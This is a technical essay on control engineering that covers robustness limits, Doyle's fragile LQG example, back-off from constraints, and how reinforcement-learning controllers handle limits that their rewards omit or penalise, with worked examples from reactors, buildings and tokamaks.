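The usual remedy is to add a limit on Ms, so that the optimiser finds the lowest error among controllers that are robust enough. This works, and it raises tracking error moderately. For the process with L = 1, a simple rule by Sigurd Skogestad, also in *PID Design*, gives a controller with an Ms of about 1.6 and an IAE of about 2.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.5 for the unconstrained optimum. Tracking error is therefore about a third higher, while the guaranteed gain margin rises from 1.7 to 2.7. Since Skogestad's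 rule doesn't minimise IAE, the best controller with the same Ms would increase the error by at most this much.

Åström and Hägglund's own method maximises the integral gain, ki = K/Ti, subject to a limit on Ms. To cancel a sudden load of one unit, the integral term must supply one unit of control action, so the error must add up to 1/ki over time. A higher integral gain therefore means a smaller total error. The limit on Ms excludes some combinations of controller settings at each frequency, and the permitted region contains the combinations that are not excluded at any frequency.

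In Åström and Hägglund's example, the process consists of four equal lags, 1/(s + 1)⁴, and the maximum sensitivity Ms may not exceed 1.4. The best PI controller has an integral gain of about 0.2. Adding derivative action lets the optimiser raise this to 0.9 while still satisfying the limit. But the response to a disturbance oscillates, and the optimum sits on a sharp edge of the permitted region, where small changes in the other settings force drastic changes in the integral gain. They call this edge the derivative cliff.

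They add that a marginal increase in the proportional gain makes this loop unstable. That cannot be right if Ms is 1.4, although such an increase does break the robustness limit. With Ms at 1.4, the loop's curve stays at least 0.71 from the point −1. This process never amplifies an oscillation, so the proportional gain would have to rise from 0.925 to at least 1.64 for the curve to reach that point.

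The oscillation occurs because 1/ki is the signed integral of the error, so overshoots subtract from it. Graham and Lathrop dropped this criterion for that reason. The limit on Ms rules out endless oscillation, but within that limit the optimiser can still improve its score by making the error alternate between positive and negative.

A designer can avoid the cliff by forbidding loops in the frequency curve, requiring the integral time to exceed some multiple of the derivative time, or minimising the absolute error instead. Åström and Hägglund chose to cap the derivative gain so that the optimum falls on a smooth part of the boundary. The integral gain is then 0.758 and the IAE 2.25, against 5.20 for the PI controller. The plain integral of the error is only 1.32, so much of the error still cancels. Requiring the integral time to be four times the derivative time, as many commercial controllers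 do, lowers the integral gain to 0.356. The capped controller has less than half the error of the PI controller at the same Ms, so the example doesn't count against limiting Ms. But an optimiser constrained on one omitted quantity will still improve its score at the expense of whatever else the formulation leaves out, in this case by allowing oscillation.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

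In optimal control theory, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) seems to provide good margins automatically. It minimises a quadratic cost of the same kind as J in the previous section, and it needs a measurement of every state of the process, meaning every variable that the process's future depends on. In continuous time, an LQR loop always tolerates a halving of the loop gain, any increase in it, or 60 degrees of extra lag.

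Real controllers seldom measure every state, so engineers usually add a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the missing states from noisy measurements and a model of the process. An LQR that acts on these estimates is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, and it is optimal for its cost when the noise is Gaussian. In 1978 John Doyle reported that LQG controllers, unlike LQRs, have no guaranteed stability margins (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026, *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*).

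Doyle's counterexample has only two states, x1 and x2:

- x1′ = x1 + x2 + w
- x2′ = x2 + m·u + w

Here u is the control action, w is random noise of intensity σ that enters both equations, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer believes is 1. The only measurement is x1 plus noise of intensity 1. The design minimises the average of q·(x1 + x2)² + u², where a larger q penalises deviations more heavily relative to control action. Without control, both states grow exponentially.

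With both states measured, the optimal action is

u = −f · (x1 + x2), where f = 2 + √(4 + q)

and the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial

s² + (m·f − 2)·s + 1

Because this polynomial is second-order, the loop is stable if and only if all its coefficients are positive, which is true for every m above 2/f. With q = 1, f is 4.24, so the loop is stable as long as the actuator has more than 0.47 of its assumed strength. There is no upper limit on its strength, so the gain margin is infinite.

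With only x1 measured, the controller uses the same f but applies it to estimates of the states. The Kalman filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted x1, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Process and filter together have four states, so the polynomial is of fourth order. Its constant term is

1 + (1 − m)·d·f

which is positive only if m is less than 1 + 1/(d·f). With q = σ = 1, this limit is 1.056. An actuator 6 per cent stronger than the designer assumed makes the optimal loop unstable, and so does one about 8 per cent weaker. Choosing other weights doesn't help much. Both d and f are always greater than 4, so the limit can never exceed 1 + 1/16, or 1.0625. At q = σ = 1,000, an error of less than a tenth of a per cent is enough.

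The fragility comes from the filter, which assumes m is 1 when it predicts the states from the commanded action. If the actuator is stronger, the controller acts on wrong predictions. Raising q has the same effect as lowering the penalty on control effort, which moves the quadratic cost towards plain ISE. In this example, the margin shrinks as the designer puts more weight on deviations relative to effort.

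The counterexample proves that optimality guarantees no stability margin, but it doesn't show that fragile LQG loops are common. An ordinary PID controller can keep the same process stable from about a third of the nominal gain upwards, so the process itself is not the problem. The margin depends heavily on how the noise enters. If w entered only the second equation, alongside the control action, the upper gain limit at q = σ = 1 would be 1.08, hardly better than before. But designing the controller as if the noise were a million times more intense, a technique called loop transfer recovery, would then raise the limit to about 6. In Doyle's version, a larger σ reduces the margin.

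MacMillan and McCuller found the same weakness in LQG controllers they computed for one of the mirror-alignment loops of LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. The controllers had to limit both the mirror's motion and the noise that the control system adds to the detector's signal. All the designs had phase margins below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. One amplified some frequencies about 70 times more than slow variations. LIGO's optics drift, so such a loop would not stay stable for long.

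MacMillan and McCuller then added an upper bound on the peak of the closed-loop response, which limits fragility much as a limit on Ms does. A bound of 1.27 corresponds to a phase margin of 45 degrees. Noise increased as they tightened the bound, but at the same phase margin as LIGO's hand-tuned controller, the new designs still lost only about a tenth as much observing range to control noise. MacMillan and McCuller calculated these results from measured noise and have not run the new designs on the detector.

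### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's example

A reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't need a Kalman filter or a model. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this avoids a weakness that arises from trusting a model. They used Doyle's process, with a control action every 0.1 seconds and the weights q and σ both set to 1,000. The reward was the negative of the quadratic cost. The policy received only the measurement and had four adjustable parameters, which the algorithm improved by gradient steps from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated each policy's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs.

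| Controller | Cost | Gain range that keeps the loop stable | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The learned policy scores 8.3 per cent worse than the optimal controller and is slightly less fragile, but a process gain 1.1 per cent above nominal still makes it unstable. The fragility comes from the reward, which is highest at the LQG controller, so a better learning algorithm would end up closer to that controller and its tiny stability margin. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that a policy trained in simulation could fail on the real machine, and one trained on a single robot could fail on others of the same type.

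Venkataraman and Seiler also tried a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, using a form of policy too simple to reproduce the LQG optimum exactly. Over 25 trials, the policies came within about 4 to 18 per cent of the optimal cost. They measured each policy's stability margin as a disk margin. A loop with a disk margin of 1.3 stays stable if its gain rises or falls by a factor of 1.3, or if a smaller change in gain is combined with some extra lag. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) illustrates the difference between separate and combined changes with a loop that tolerates a 3.6-fold rise in gain or 29 degrees of lag separately, but has a disk margin of only 1.59. The learned aircraft policies had disk margins from 1.013 to 1.31, so near-optimal policies differed in fragility, but their rewards hardly reflected the difference.

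Venkataraman and Seiler propose a remedy that changes the training but not the reward. During each training run, the simulator multiplies the control action by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. A policy that is stable only at the nominal gain does very badly in many runs, which lowers its average reward, so the algorithm also optimises for robustness. In both examples, increasing b from 0 to 40 per cent raised disk margins but worsened performance under nominal conditions. Because a disk margin also covers extra lag, training against gain errors gave the policies some protection against delay too.

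Adding more process noise during training made the margins on Doyle's example smaller. Noise disturbs the process from outside, whereas an error in the gain changes how the process responds to the controller. Reducing the penalty on deviations did improve the margins, but Venkataraman and Seiler warn that the effects of such reward changes can be hard to predict in more complex problems.

### How far theory supports the remedy

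Training on randomly varied versions of a process, known as domain randomisation, has become standard practice in robotics, and recent theory covers its simplest case, LQR with every state measured. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with suitably chosen variations, the performance lost by having to learn the process from data shrinks as fast as possible as data accumulate. It also finds that robust control works better when data are scarce, because robust control can stabilise a process that the designer knows only roughly. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) shows that drawing new variations at every training step leads to the controller with the best average performance, and that the results vary less than with a fixed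 set.

Domain randomisation optimises an average, however, and *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) notes that it lacks the rigorous stability guarantees that are central to control. A limit on Ms, by contrast, guarantees stability for every deviation up to a stated size. These three analyses also assume that every state is measured, whereas Doyle's example depends on one being unmeasured.

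Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, take up the partly measured case and ask how much data a learner needs. In their version of Doyle's process, the learner knows everything except the strength of the actuator, and a single number σ sets both the penalty on control action and the sensor noise. They prove a lower bound on the extra cost that any algorithm incurs when it turns N recorded runs into a fixed linear controller. On this process, the bound is proportional to

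1/(N · σ^1.5)

so if σ is a hundred times smaller, the learner needs a thousand times as many runs to reach the same extra cost. The cost of the ideal controller, meanwhile, settles to a constant, so it gives no sign that the problem has become harder to learn. Better sensors make matters worse here, because they encourage a more aggressive controller that depends more heavily on the exact strength of the actuator. Giving the policy a longer history of measurements, a common approach in reinforcement learning, cannot get round the bound.

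Lee and colleagues call their example contrived, but they found the same growth rate in a variant whose process is stable without control. They also show that a digital controller, which acts only at intervals, can be fragile even with full measurement. On the same process with both states measured, a gain error of 2√σ, or 2 per cent for σ = 0.0001, destabilises the LQR loop. Designing for more noise than is present can restore robustness, but the controller then scores worse on the original cost function once data are plentiful.

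## Why the best permitted score usually lies on the limit

When an optimisation problem includes a limit, the best permitted solution seldom leaves a margin. Åström and Hägglund's best controller under a cap on Ms was on the edge of the region that the cap allowed. The same happens with limits on temperature, pressure and almost any other quantity when moving towards the limit improves the score.

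### The optimum on the boundary

Suppose a designer wants the controller settings x that give the lowest score f(x), subject to the limit g(x) ≤ 0. For the vessel, g would be the peak temperature minus 122 °C. Suppose also that the problem is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph of f never passes below the graph, and that any setting on a straight line between two permitted settings is also permitted. If the unrestricted optimum x* is unique and breaks the limit, the best permitted setting must lie on the limit.

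To see why, take any permitted setting x₁ that has room to spare, and move a small fraction t of the way from x₁ towards x*. Convexity gives

f(x₁ + t·(x* − x₁)) ≤ (1 − t)·f(x₁) + t·f(x*) < f(x₁)

so the move improves the score. Because x₁ had room to spare, a short enough move stays within the limit, and x₁ can't have been the best. This rules out every setting with room to spare.

Without convexity, the score may have a second minimum well inside the limit that is lower than any value on the boundary. If the unrestricted optimum satisfies the limit, adding the limit does not change the optimum. Engineers call a limit active when the optimum touches it. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, defines an active constraint as one that a plant should hold at its maximum or minimum value to achieve the best steady-state economics under current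 conditions. A change in prices or disturbances can therefore make a limit active or inactive.

The vessel's step from 100 to 120 °C is a convex problem in the damping ratio ζ. With the natural frequency fixed at 1 radian per minute, the ISE is 400·(ζ + 1/(4ζ)), which is lowest at ζ = 0.5, where the temperature peaks at 123.3 °C. More damping always lowers the peak, so a limit of 122 °C sets a minimum value of ζ. A peak of 122 °C is an overshoot of 10 per cent, which requires

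exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) = 0.1, so ζ = ln 10 / √(π² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 0.59

At this setting the ISE is 405.6, so obeying the limit raises it only 1.4 per cent above the unrestricted minimum.

The new optimum leaves no margin for error, however. If the process responds about 4 per cent more strongly than the model, the damping ratio in the vessel's PI loop falls to 0.58, the temperature peaks at 122.1 °C and the heater trips. (The trip acts as soon as the temperature reaches 122 °C, so a designer would have to aim very slightly lower.) With a damping ratio of 0.7, the ISE would be about 4 per cent higher than at the new optimum, but the process could respond 40 per cent more strongly than the model before the heater tripped.

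### What a degree of margin costs

A Lagrange multiplier puts a price on the limit. The designer looks for the point where the slopes of the score and the limit balance:

f′(x) + λ·g′(x) = 0

Here λ (lambda) is the multiplier. It is zero for an inactive limit. For an active limit, it is how much the best score improves per unit as the designer relaxes the limit slightly, and the score worsens at the same rate when the designer adds a small margin. At ζ = 0.59, raising the damping ratio increases the vessel's ISE at a rate of 114 units, and lowers the peak at a rate of 12 °C, per unit of ζ. Dividing the first rate by the second gives λ = 9.5 ISE units per degree.

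| Highest permitted peak | Best ζ | ISE (°C²·min) | λ (ISE units per °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 °C | 0.50 | 400.0 | 0 |
| 123 °C | 0.52 | 400.2 | 1.7 |
| 122 °C | 0.59 | 405.6 | 9.5 |
| 121 °C | 0.69 | 420.9 | 22.9 |

Moving the first fraction of a degree away from the minimum barely worsens the score, because the curve is flat there, but each further degree worsens it more. An optimiser that ignores the limit therefore gives up some margin for practically no gain in score.

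How much an extra degree of margin worsens the score also depends on what else the designer can adjust. If the gain of the PI controller is the only free setting, changing the damping also changes the speed, and the ISE becomes 200 + 800ζ². The limit of 122 °C then gives an ISE of 480 and a multiplier of 79, so another degree of margin would worsen the score by about 16 per cent. A designer under pressure to improve the score then has a much stronger reason to use up the margin.

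When the multiplier is positive, the optimum shifts as soon as the limit moves. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) shows this in a simulated nuclear reactor that had to follow a changing demand for power. A supervisory algorithm adjusted the set points to respect several limits. At 700 seconds, the minimum allowed value for one temperature fell by 0.25 °C, and the algorithm immediately used the extra room to bring the reactor's power closer to its target. A limit on another temperature was inactive throughout, so relaxing it slightly would have made no difference.

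### Random variation and back-off

In steady operation, disturbances keep moving the vessel's temperature around its set point. Suppose the temperature follows a normal distribution and the set point lies k standard deviations below the limit. If the trip were disconnected, the temperature would spend the following share of its time above the limit:

| k | Share of time above the limit |
|---|---|
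| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

A set point exactly on the limit would be best for a process that never varied, but a real process varies and would be over the limit half the time. Engineers therefore keep the set point some distance from the limit, called the back-off. In a student project on distillation, Haarsaker gives a tank's explosion temperature as an example of a limit that needs a back-off, and notes that backing off moves the plant away from its most profitable operating point. For a small back-off, the loss is roughly the multiplier times the distance.

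The right k depends on what happens when the limit is crossed. Violating a limit 0.13 per cent of the time means violating it for about 12 hours a year, which may be tolerable for a product specification, but if the limit triggers a trip, a single crossing stops production. If the vessel's temperature takes an effectively independent value every ten minutes, it has 52,560 chances a year to cross the limit, and k = 3 gives about 71 crossings. Reducing that to one a year, the most that HSE's guidance allows for a "low demand" safety function, requires a k of about 4.1.

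### Reducing the variation and moving the set point

Because the back-off is k standard deviations, better control can make it smaller. The usual industrial practice, sometimes called "squeeze and shift", is to reduce the variance first and then move the set point closer to the limit. In a doctoral thesis on plantwide control, Kumar writes that controlling the active limits tightly lets a plant run as close to them as possible, with negligible back-off. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* presents a method that selects the whole control structure by how much money the necessary back-offs would lose.

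With a standard deviation of 1 °C and k = 3, the vessel's set point would be 119 °C. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 °C allows a set point of 120.5 °C. The expected share of time above 122 °C is 0.13 per cent in both cases. The extra 1.5 °C is useful if the product forms faster at higher temperatures.

The distance to the limit has also halved, from 3 to 1.5 °C. If an unforeseen upset raises the average temperature by 2 °C, the average at the old set point becomes 121 °C, one standard deviation below the limit, and the temperature is above 122 °C for 16 per cent of the time. At the new set point, the average becomes 122.5 °C, one standard deviation above the limit, and the temperature is above 122 °C for 84 per cent of the time.

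This comparison assumes that the better controller does not reduce the upset. If it halves the upset, the average rises by only 1 °C, to 121.5 °C, and the temperature is above the limit 16 per cent of the time, the same as before the change. Squeeze and shift is therefore safe against disturbances that the new controller suppresses as well as it suppressed those in the plant's records. It is not guaranteed to be safe against others. By Bode's integral, a controller that reduces slow variation usually amplifies some faster variation, and no controller can correct an error in its own sensor. A sensor that reads 1 °C too low would raise the share of time above the limit to 2.3 per cent at the old set point and 16 per cent at the new one.

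Haarsaker examined a variant in which the back-off shrinks while disturbances are small and grows again when they increase. This recovers some of the lost profit during calm periods, but it relies on detecting an increase early enough to move the plant away from the limit.

### How predictive controllers compute back-off

A model predictive controller can include back-off in its plan. Instead of requiring the predicted temperature to stay below 122 °C at every step, it requires the prediction j steps ahead to stay below 122 − bⱼ, where the back-off bⱼ covers the disturbances that could arrive in the meantime. Let e be the difference between the actual and the planned temperature. A simple model is

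eⱼ₊₁ = a·eⱼ + wⱼ

where w is the new disturbance at each step and a is the fraction of an existing deviation that feedback leaves uncorrected one step later.

Robust predictive control assumes that no disturbance exceeds some bound W and protects against the worst sequence, in which every disturbance pushes the temperature upwards as hard as possible. The back-off is then

bⱼ = W·(1 + a + a² + … + aʲ⁻¹)

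which approaches W/(1 − a). Stochastic predictive control accepts a small probability of crossing the limit. If the disturbances are independent and normal with standard deviation s, their variances add up, and

bⱼ = k·s·√(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²ʲ⁻²)

which approaches k·s/√(1 − a²). For the vessel, let one step be a minute and take a = 0.8, s = 0.3 °C, k = 3 and W = 0.9 °C:

| Minutes ahead | Stochastic back-off | Robust back-off |
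|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 °C | 0.90 °C |
| 2 | 1.15 °C | 1.62 °C |
| 5 | 1.42 °C | 3.03 °C |
| Long run | 1.50 °C | 4.50 °C |

The long-run standard deviation is 0.5 °C, so the stochastic method again gives a set point of 120.5 °C. The robust method gives 117.5 °C because it allows for a long run of extreme disturbances, which almost never occurs when disturbances are independent. But it guarantees that the temperature never crosses the limit if the model is right and no disturbance exceeds 0.9 °C.

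For a given back-off, the share of time above the limit depends on the shape of the distribution. If the designer knows only the mean and the standard deviation, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality guarantees that a back-off of k standard deviations keeps this share to at most 1/(1 + k²). For k = 3 that is 10 per cent, and guaranteeing 0.13 per cent would require a back-off of about 27 standard deviations. Few designers could accept such a large back-off, so they usually rely on an assumed distribution or on simulation.

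For nonlinear processes, simulation is often the practical choice. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tightens each limit by a back-off and runs many random simulations to see how often the process still respects the original limit. It then looks for the smallest back-off that meets the required probability, because a larger one would make the policy too cautious and reduce its reward. In a simulated process with uncertain starting concentrations, *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) reports violations of almost 50 per cent of the constraints when the back-offs are zero, which is the effect predicted in the k = 0 row.

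Back-off can also prevent an optimiser from reaching the best operating point. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) tests an algorithm that improves a process by experimenting on it, with enough back-off to cover measurement noise of three standard deviations. The algorithm violated no constraints in three test problems, but the paper also describes it getting stuck at a point where it could not progress further without reducing the back-off.

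Engineers can use robust calculations to choose the set point itself. Brandner, Gros and Lucia (2025) did this in *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control*, obtaining a set point of 126 °C for a simulated reactor with an upper limit of 140 °C. Back-off may not account for the whole 14 °C gap, because the best temperature for the chemistry could be below the limit anyway.

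### Chemical plants

Large plants usually divide control between two layers. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* that an upper layer calculates the set points that minimise an economic cost subject to the plant's limits, and lower-level controllers, typically PID, track them. The upper layer's solution often puts several quantities at their limits. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020) say the simplest approach is to control those quantities at their limits, possibly with some back-off.

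The best permitted score can lie on several limits at once, as it does in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that control researchers have used as a test problem since 1990. In *Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant*, Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues count eight quantities that can still be varied in steady operation once the plant meets its production targets. At the lowest operating cost, about $114 an hour, five of the eight are at their limits. The reactor pressure is at its maximum, the reactor level is at its minimum, the agitator runs at full speed, and two valves are shut.

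Only the pressure and the level need back-off. A shut valve can't close any further, but a disturbance can push the pressure past its limit of 2,895 kilopascals. In one simulation, a change in the feed composition raised the pressure, but the controllers kept it below the limit.

An optimum calculated for normal conditions may become impossible when conditions change. If the feed contains more inert gas, the plant has to vent (purge) more of it. The best purge flow is normally 211 standard cubic metres an hour, but with the extra inert gas the plant needs at least 351 to stay within its limits. Larsson and colleagues therefore reject a fixed purge flow. They recommend holding five quantities at their limits and controlling three others, including the reactor temperature, whose best values hardly change with disturbances. In the best case, the combined loss over the disturbances they considered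 was $3.80 an hour.

Skogestad describes a simpler arrangement for a gas well, where an operator who wants maximum production can set the requested valve opening to infinity. A pressure controller reduces the flow if the well pressure falls to 170 bar, because lower pressure may damage the reservoir. If the compressor reaches full speed first, another controller cuts the feed instead. The plant runs at whichever limit it meets first, without any model or online optimisation. Skogestad also recommends setting a plant's throughput at its bottleneck, because the controller can then hold the bottleneck as close as possible to its limit.

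Dony and Yang (2025) report both cost and violations in *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning and Koopman Theory for Enhanced Model Predictive Control Performance*. They simulated a reactor for about half a year with real electricity prices, so a controller could save money by producing more when power was cheap and storing the product.

| Controller | Relative cost | Violation rate over the run |
|---|---|---|
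| Predictive control, model fitted to data | 0.90 | 8.84% |
| Neural network policy | 0.91 | 0.24% |
| Predictive control, model retrained by reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 0.22% |

The cheapest controller saved about 1 per cent compared with the neural network, but its violation rate was 37 times as high. The controllers differ in design as well as in caution, so the table doesn't show how much of the cost difference comes from caution. Still, someone choosing by cost alone would have picked the controller with the highest violation rate.

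### Heating at the edge of comfort

In winter, a cooler building loses less heat, so the cheapest permitted temperature is usually the lowest that its occupants accept. Predictive controllers for buildings normally treat comfort as a range of temperatures. Going half a degree outside that range for an hour harms nobody, so designers can let the occupants decide how much discomfort to accept. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026), the user sets a budget in kelvin-hours before operation begins. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour.

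*Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* permits an average violation rate of 5 per cent for the comfort bound and adjusts its allowance for disturbances during operation. In the 2024 experiments with a heat pump, the rate stayed below 5 per cent in mild weather while the pump used little energy. The comfort bound was no longer an active limit, and forcing the rate up to 5 per cent would have increased consumption.

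Such controllers can save substantial energy. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a trial in an occupied house in which predictive control saved 18.1 per cent of energy and a reinforcement learning controller saved 20.9 per cent, though the difference between the two was within the uncertainty. In a simulated year, the savings were only 7 to 8 per cent. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists an earlier trial in a Swiss demonstration building that saved 26 to 32 per cent without compromising comfort. Some of these savings may come from better timing of the heating rather than from running near the comfort bound.

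### Fusion plasma below a predicted instability

A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields so that nuclei in the plasma can fuse. Higher plasma pressure yields more fusion energy, but it can trigger a tearing instability, which breaks up the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma. The plasma may then collapse in a disruption, and in a large tokamak even a few disruptions can cause irreversible damage.

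Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to run near this limit on purpose. The controller sets the power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and adjusts the plasma's shape. A neural network predicts the normalised pressure βN and the likelihood T of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds ahead, and the reward is

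- βN, if T is below a threshold k
- k − T, otherwise

(Here k is a probability threshold, not the number of standard deviations above.) When βN is about 2, the reward drops from about 2 to about zero as the predicted risk T rises past k. The best policy therefore raises the pressure until the predicted risk is just below k.

Under conventional control with a target βN of 2.3, the plasma became unstable after 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1. A run with a target of 1.7 stayed stable. The learned controller with k = 0.5 kept the estimated risk just below the threshold until the planned end of the run and achieved more pressure over time than the stable run at 1.7. The run with k = 0.7 also reached the planned end, although the controller raised the pressure more aggressively early on and the risk then stayed at around 0.7.

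The most cautious setting, k = 0.2, failed. The controller held the risk below 0.2 for 5 seconds, but an instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The prediction model could have forecast it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller did try to cut the beam power, but it had already lowered the power to its lower bound to keep the risk down. That bound was there to keep the plasma in its high-performance state, and the training had not included it. Seo and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal threshold, but they ran each setting only once, so the order of the results could be partly chance.

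Later researchers on the same machine have tried to avoid instability without giving up heating power. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, object that earlier methods, including that of Seo and colleagues, reduce energy output by cutting beam power. They also object to added torque, although Seo and colleagues kept beam torque low in their experiments. Before each run, the 2025 method chooses where to aim microwave heating. It avoided tearing in four of eight high-performance runs, compared with about 23 per cent of earlier runs in the same configuration. Eight runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

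*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a more gradual response. When the predicted risk of tearing passes 10 per cent, the controller turns one microwave source towards the surface where the instability forms, and it turns a second at 20 per cent. Separate hard limits restrict every command sent to the equipment. If an essential measurement fails, the controller sends no command, though the paper acknowledges that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

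### When running near a limit is sound

Processes are often most profitable or efficient near a limit. Roffel and Chin state flatly in *Constraint Control* that process operation is optimal near a constraint. Keeping a margin reduces profit or efficiency every hour, whether or not a disturbance arrives, so margin that protects against nothing is waste. A controller that holds a process close to a limit may therefore be doing what its designers intended.

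Whether it is sound to run close to a limit depends first on what lies beyond it. Roffel and Chin distinguish soft constraints, which a process can approach from either side, from hard ones, which it should not or physically cannot cross. Running close to a comfort bound or a normal operating limit is reasonable if harm begins only some distance past it and independent protection covers that distance. Running the vessel just below its trip point, however, uses the protection as part of ordinary control.

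The back-off also has to match the plant's current condition. A standard deviation calculated from last year's records doesn't reflect a new supplier's feed or recent sensor drift, so engineers need to recalculate it after such changes. They also need to add an allowance to the back-off for errors that never appear as variation.

The controller must also be able to move the process away from the limit. The vessel's controller can't do this because its heater can't cool, and the failed fusion run had the same weakness. Checking the distance to one limit isn't enough if the action that keeps the process within it is itself at a limit.

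Designers also have to decide which limit to relax when they can't meet all of them. Skogestad's example is a cow barn where a fan keeps carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. On a cold day, slowing the fan keeps the cows warm but lets carbon dioxide build up. When carbon dioxide reaches its limit, the fan has to hold it there, and an expensive heater controls the temperature instead. If the heater reaches full power and the barn cools to 0 °C, the control system drops the 1,000 limit and slows the fan, letting carbon dioxide rise to as much as 3,000 parts per million. Above that the cows would get sick, so the system lets the temperature fall instead.

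In the barn, the designer chose each limit and the order in which to abandon them. Under the vessel's ISE-optimal controller, the temperature peaks at 123.3 °C only because the score left out the trip. A temperature record alone may not show whether the designer chose the margin or it resulted from such an omission. But a designer who chose the margin can state the limit, the assumed variation and the expected violation rate, and the plant's operators can check all three.

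## How reinforcement learning treats a limit that its reward omits or prices

A learned policy has no stated margin that operators could check. How close it runs to a limit depends on its training, and largely on whether the designer left the limit out of the reward, penalised crossing it, or capped how much the policy could cross it.

### A reactor trained without its temperature limit

Bloor and colleagues tested the effect of leaving a limit out of the reward on PC-Gym's stirred tank reactor, whose basic reward scores only a concentration. They set a permitted temperature range of 321 to 327 kelvin and trained two policies with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm in which one neural network chooses the actions and another estimates the reward that will follow. One policy received the basic squared-error reward, and the other also received a penalty proportional to how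 far the temperature went outside the range. They compared both policies with a predictive controller that treated the range as a constraint and had a perfect model, including advance knowledge of every random variation.

| Controller | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Policy with the plain squared-error reward | 0.0727 |
| Policy with the penalty | 0.0003 |
| Predictive controller with a perfect model | 0 |

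The policy trained without a penalty broke the limits mainly by overshooting after set-point changes. The reaction rate depends on the temperature, so changing the concentration quickly requires pushing the temperature past its final value. The reward without the penalty favours the quick change regardless of temperature.

Bloor and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of runs in which the temperature leaves its range at any point, but their figures of 0.0727 and 0.0003 can't fit that definition. They ran each policy 50 times, so every such share would be a multiple of 0.02. The figures match 218 and 1 out of 3,000 steps, which is the total for 50 runs of 60 steps each.

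The unpenalised policy's violation rate of 7 per cent is counted per step, which makes the policy look better than it is. It spent more than four steps of an average run outside the range, or nearly two minutes in every 25. The runs differ only by a little measurement noise, so most of them probably left the range. If leaving the range triggered a shutdown, the violation rate per run could be close to 100 per cent. The penalised policy broke the limits in one run out of 50.

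Bloor and colleagues also trained only one policy with each reward. Another training run with different random numbers might have produced a more or less cautious policy, and running the same policy fifty times doesn't measure that variation.

The temperature penalty has a weight of 1, to give tracking and temperature equal importance, but its effect depends on the units. The reward scales the concentration by its range, so a jump in the set point from 0.85 to 0.90 lowers the reward by 0.028 points a step until the policy reacts. A temperature 1 kelvin outside its allowed range lowers the reward by 0.02 points if the designer scales it in the same way, by the 50 kelvin that the observations span, but by a full point if the designer leaves it in kelvin. Training would push the policy far more strongly to stay in range with the unscaled penalty, although the weight is 1 in both cases.

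### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the vessel's product would form best at a temperature a of 126 °C, while the limit L is still 122 °C. A designer scores the steady temperature x by its squared distance from a, so lower is better, and adds a quadratic penalty of weight λ for exceeding the limit. Above L, the total is

(x − a)² + λ·(x − L)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the violation that remains at the optimum:

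x − L = (a − L)/(1 + λ)

This is positive for every finite λ. A quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, so the first small step over it adds almost no penalty, while the score still improves at a rate of 2·(a − L) per degree.

A linear penalty has the same slope everywhere above the limit. The total is then

(x − a)² + λ·(x − L)

with its minimum at x = a − λ/2. That lies above the limit as long as λ is smaller than 2·(a − L), which is 8 here. From that weight upwards, the best temperature is exactly L.

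| Weight λ | Violation with quadratic penalty | Violation with linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 °C | 3.5 °C |
| 4 | 0.80 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 8 | 0.44 °C | 0 |
| 100 | 0.04 °C | 0 |

A violation of 0.04 °C is harmless for most product specifications, but it still trips the heater. The designer can compensate by starting the penalty below the limit. With a weight of 9 and a quadratic penalty that begins at 121.5 °C, the temperature settles at 121.95 °C.

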